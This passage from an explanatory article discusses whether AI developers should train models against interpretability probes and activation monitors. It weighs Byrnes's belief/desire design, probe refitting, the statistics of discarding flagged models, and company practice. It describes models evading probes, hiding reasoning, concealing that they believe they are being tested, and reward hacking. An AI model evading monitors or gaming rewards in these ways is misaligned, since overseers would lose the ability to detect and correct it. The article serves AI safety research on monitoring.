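The division makes economic sense, because training runs a tool billions of times and a final audit may need it only once. But the tools may not be independent, as Goodfire also points out. The most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so training that made the assumption false could cause them all to fail at once. Goodfire calls the possible solutions "hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

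### When the loop does not undermine itself

Byrnes agrees completely with Yudkowsky's argument in the simple case. He defends a different design, which he thinks the human brain already uses.

People feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes infers that some part of the brain detects this belief and turns it into a reward. In effect, the brain reads out its own internal activity and learns from the result, yet people don't normally lose the ability to tell whether their friends are happy.

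Byrnes's explanation depends on separating beliefs from desires. Beliefs improve through prediction. Someone who expects a friend to be cheerful and finds them in tears will revise the belief, however unwelcome the news. Desires work like a score that the brain attaches to a thought or plan, and rewards adjust that score. The readout reads the beliefs, and the resulting reward changes the desires. Because the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs, no learning signal pushes them into a form that the readout would miss.

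The separation prevents only the most direct failure. A person who feels bad when a friend suffers can help the friend, but can also stop answering the friend's calls. The belief system would still be accurate, but it would receive less bad news.

In February 2026, Byrnes added a correction that weakens the argument further. Suppose an AI system built this way has a deception probe connected to its reward, and the system can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. Rewards will not create the second plan. But if the system happens to try it, rewards will make it more common, and they may also favour half-formed plans that lead towards it. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the usual one, and says it deserves study but might never work.

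Current language models do not meet his condition. The same weights store a model's knowledge of the world and its behavioral tendencies, and reinforcement learning updates all of those weights. So a probe on a model in training reads activations that any reward can alter, even when no gradient passes through the probe.

Running the probe on a frozen copy satisfies part of the condition, because the reward can't change the network that the probe reads. But the probe then reads only how the original model represents a text. In Byrnes's design, by contrast, the readout applies to the same beliefs the system uses to plan. If a language model developed a new plan during training and its text showed no sign of it, a probe on the frozen copy couldn't detect the plan.

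A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested enforcing the separation with gradient routing, a technique that limits which weights a training signal can change. Rewards from readouts would then change only the weights responsible for desires. This would bring a language model closer to meeting the condition, but nobody knows whether such weights exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

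### Keeping the probe fixed or refitting it

When a probe used in training starts to fail, the developer can refit it to the model's new activations. This makes the training more effective at changing behaviour, but Nanda thinks it could also do more lasting harm. If the probe never changes, training may only move the activations until that probe misses them, and a new probe can probably find the information again. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, the model loses each easy way of evading it and might end up with representations that no probe of that kind can read.

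A reader disputed this by separating three outcomes. The model may improve without changing its representations, change them in a way that leaves a new probe able to work, or change them in a way that doesn't. If the first probe fails but a new one works, the model has so far made only the second kind of change. The reader saw no reason why the next round should be more dangerous than the one before. Nanda replied that the pressure accumulates, and that repeated refitting would "eventually break your ability to probe".

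Nine safe rounds are some evidence that the tenth will be safe, but each round also removes one more way for the model to evade a probe while leaving the information readable. The evidence so far suggests that the information stays readable. When Libon and colleagues refitted a probe after every training step, new probes still detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes had before training. But those models were small and the training was short, so the result is only weak evidence about a frontier model trained this way for months.

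Another participant in the debate expected rewards to be more dangerous than gradients. They thought a gradient through a probe would break only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model a general way of hiding that also worked against other probes. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, however, rewards damaged the original probe less than gradients did, and new probes also worked. These results are evidence against the prediction for small models and fairly short training.

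Based on these results, developers may have good reason to refit the probe if they only want to change a model's behaviour. Those who also need to read the model's activations later should be more careful, and should keep a different kind of detector out of the process from the start.

### Using up a monitor

Keeping a monitor purely for testing doesn't remove the pressure on it. Suppose that each time a company trains a model, there is a 50% chance that the model is safe, a 40% chance that it is unsafe in a way the monitor catches, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe in a way the monitor misses. The company discards every model that fails the test and trains another. The chance that the model it finally keeps is unsafe is

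0.10 / (0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 17%

Training on the monitor's scores would be safer only if it led to a hidden failure less than 17% of the time. If it caused the monitor to miss every model it would otherwise have caught, hidden failures would occur 50% of the time. If it made most of those models safe, the rate could be well below 17%. This calculation, adapted from a comment in the debate, shows that training on readouts has to do better than an imperfect alternative.

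But it leaves out a benefit of testing. A company that discards four models in ten knows something is wrong with its training and can look for the cause. Training on the scores could produce models that all pass, and the company might never find out it had a problem.

One proposal is to run safety evaluations on the last version of the model before training on readouts, and to make that version available alongside the new one. This would preserve a model whose monitors still worked. But the evaluations would give only indirect evidence about the newer model, which could have learned something harmful since.

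Developers might also make models easier to monitor without using a monitor in training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries a lot of information about its final output. The method also needs no labels of good and bad behaviour. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. In models whose reasoning had not degraded in this way, it also helped both probes and readers of the reasoning to predict unsafe answers. The training still rewards a proxy, which a model might exploit, but it doesn't directly reward the model for looking innocent.

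### What developers say they do

In early 2026, Nanda doubted that interpretability was yet a test worth protecting. He knew of no lie detector he trusted, and he considered the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) experimental.

Anthropic now depends more on readouts of its models' activations. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written descriptions of activations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

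*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains that Anthropic considers this work urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, losing a monitor that reads activations matters more.

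These statements are about monitoring and auditing and don't establish a policy on training. A company that monitors a training run may or may not add the scores to the reward. Only an explicit statement would settle which readouts it trains on and which it keeps for testing.

A less direct way of using readouts falls between those two. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a reward without doing the task. The company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models, depending on the model and benchmark. It proposes using the probes to pause training runs and to find broken or impossible tasks, which developers would fix before training continued. The model gets no reward for a low probe score, so training puts much less pressure on it to evade the probe. Some pressure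 remains, because developers will tend not to fix tasks where the model cheats without triggering the probe.

Companies that sell these methods are also working more closely with companies that train frontier models. In early 2026, critics feared that Goodfire would help frontier companies train on internals, while Nanda, who had spoken to Goodfire, didn't think this was its main plan. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Goodfire as one of four organisations that will assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire.

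Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He quotes OpenAI's description of the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", with OpenAI's own researchers using the findings to improve safety. That description is broad enough to cover both watching a training run and changing what the model learns from it, though it doesn't confirm what the critics feared.
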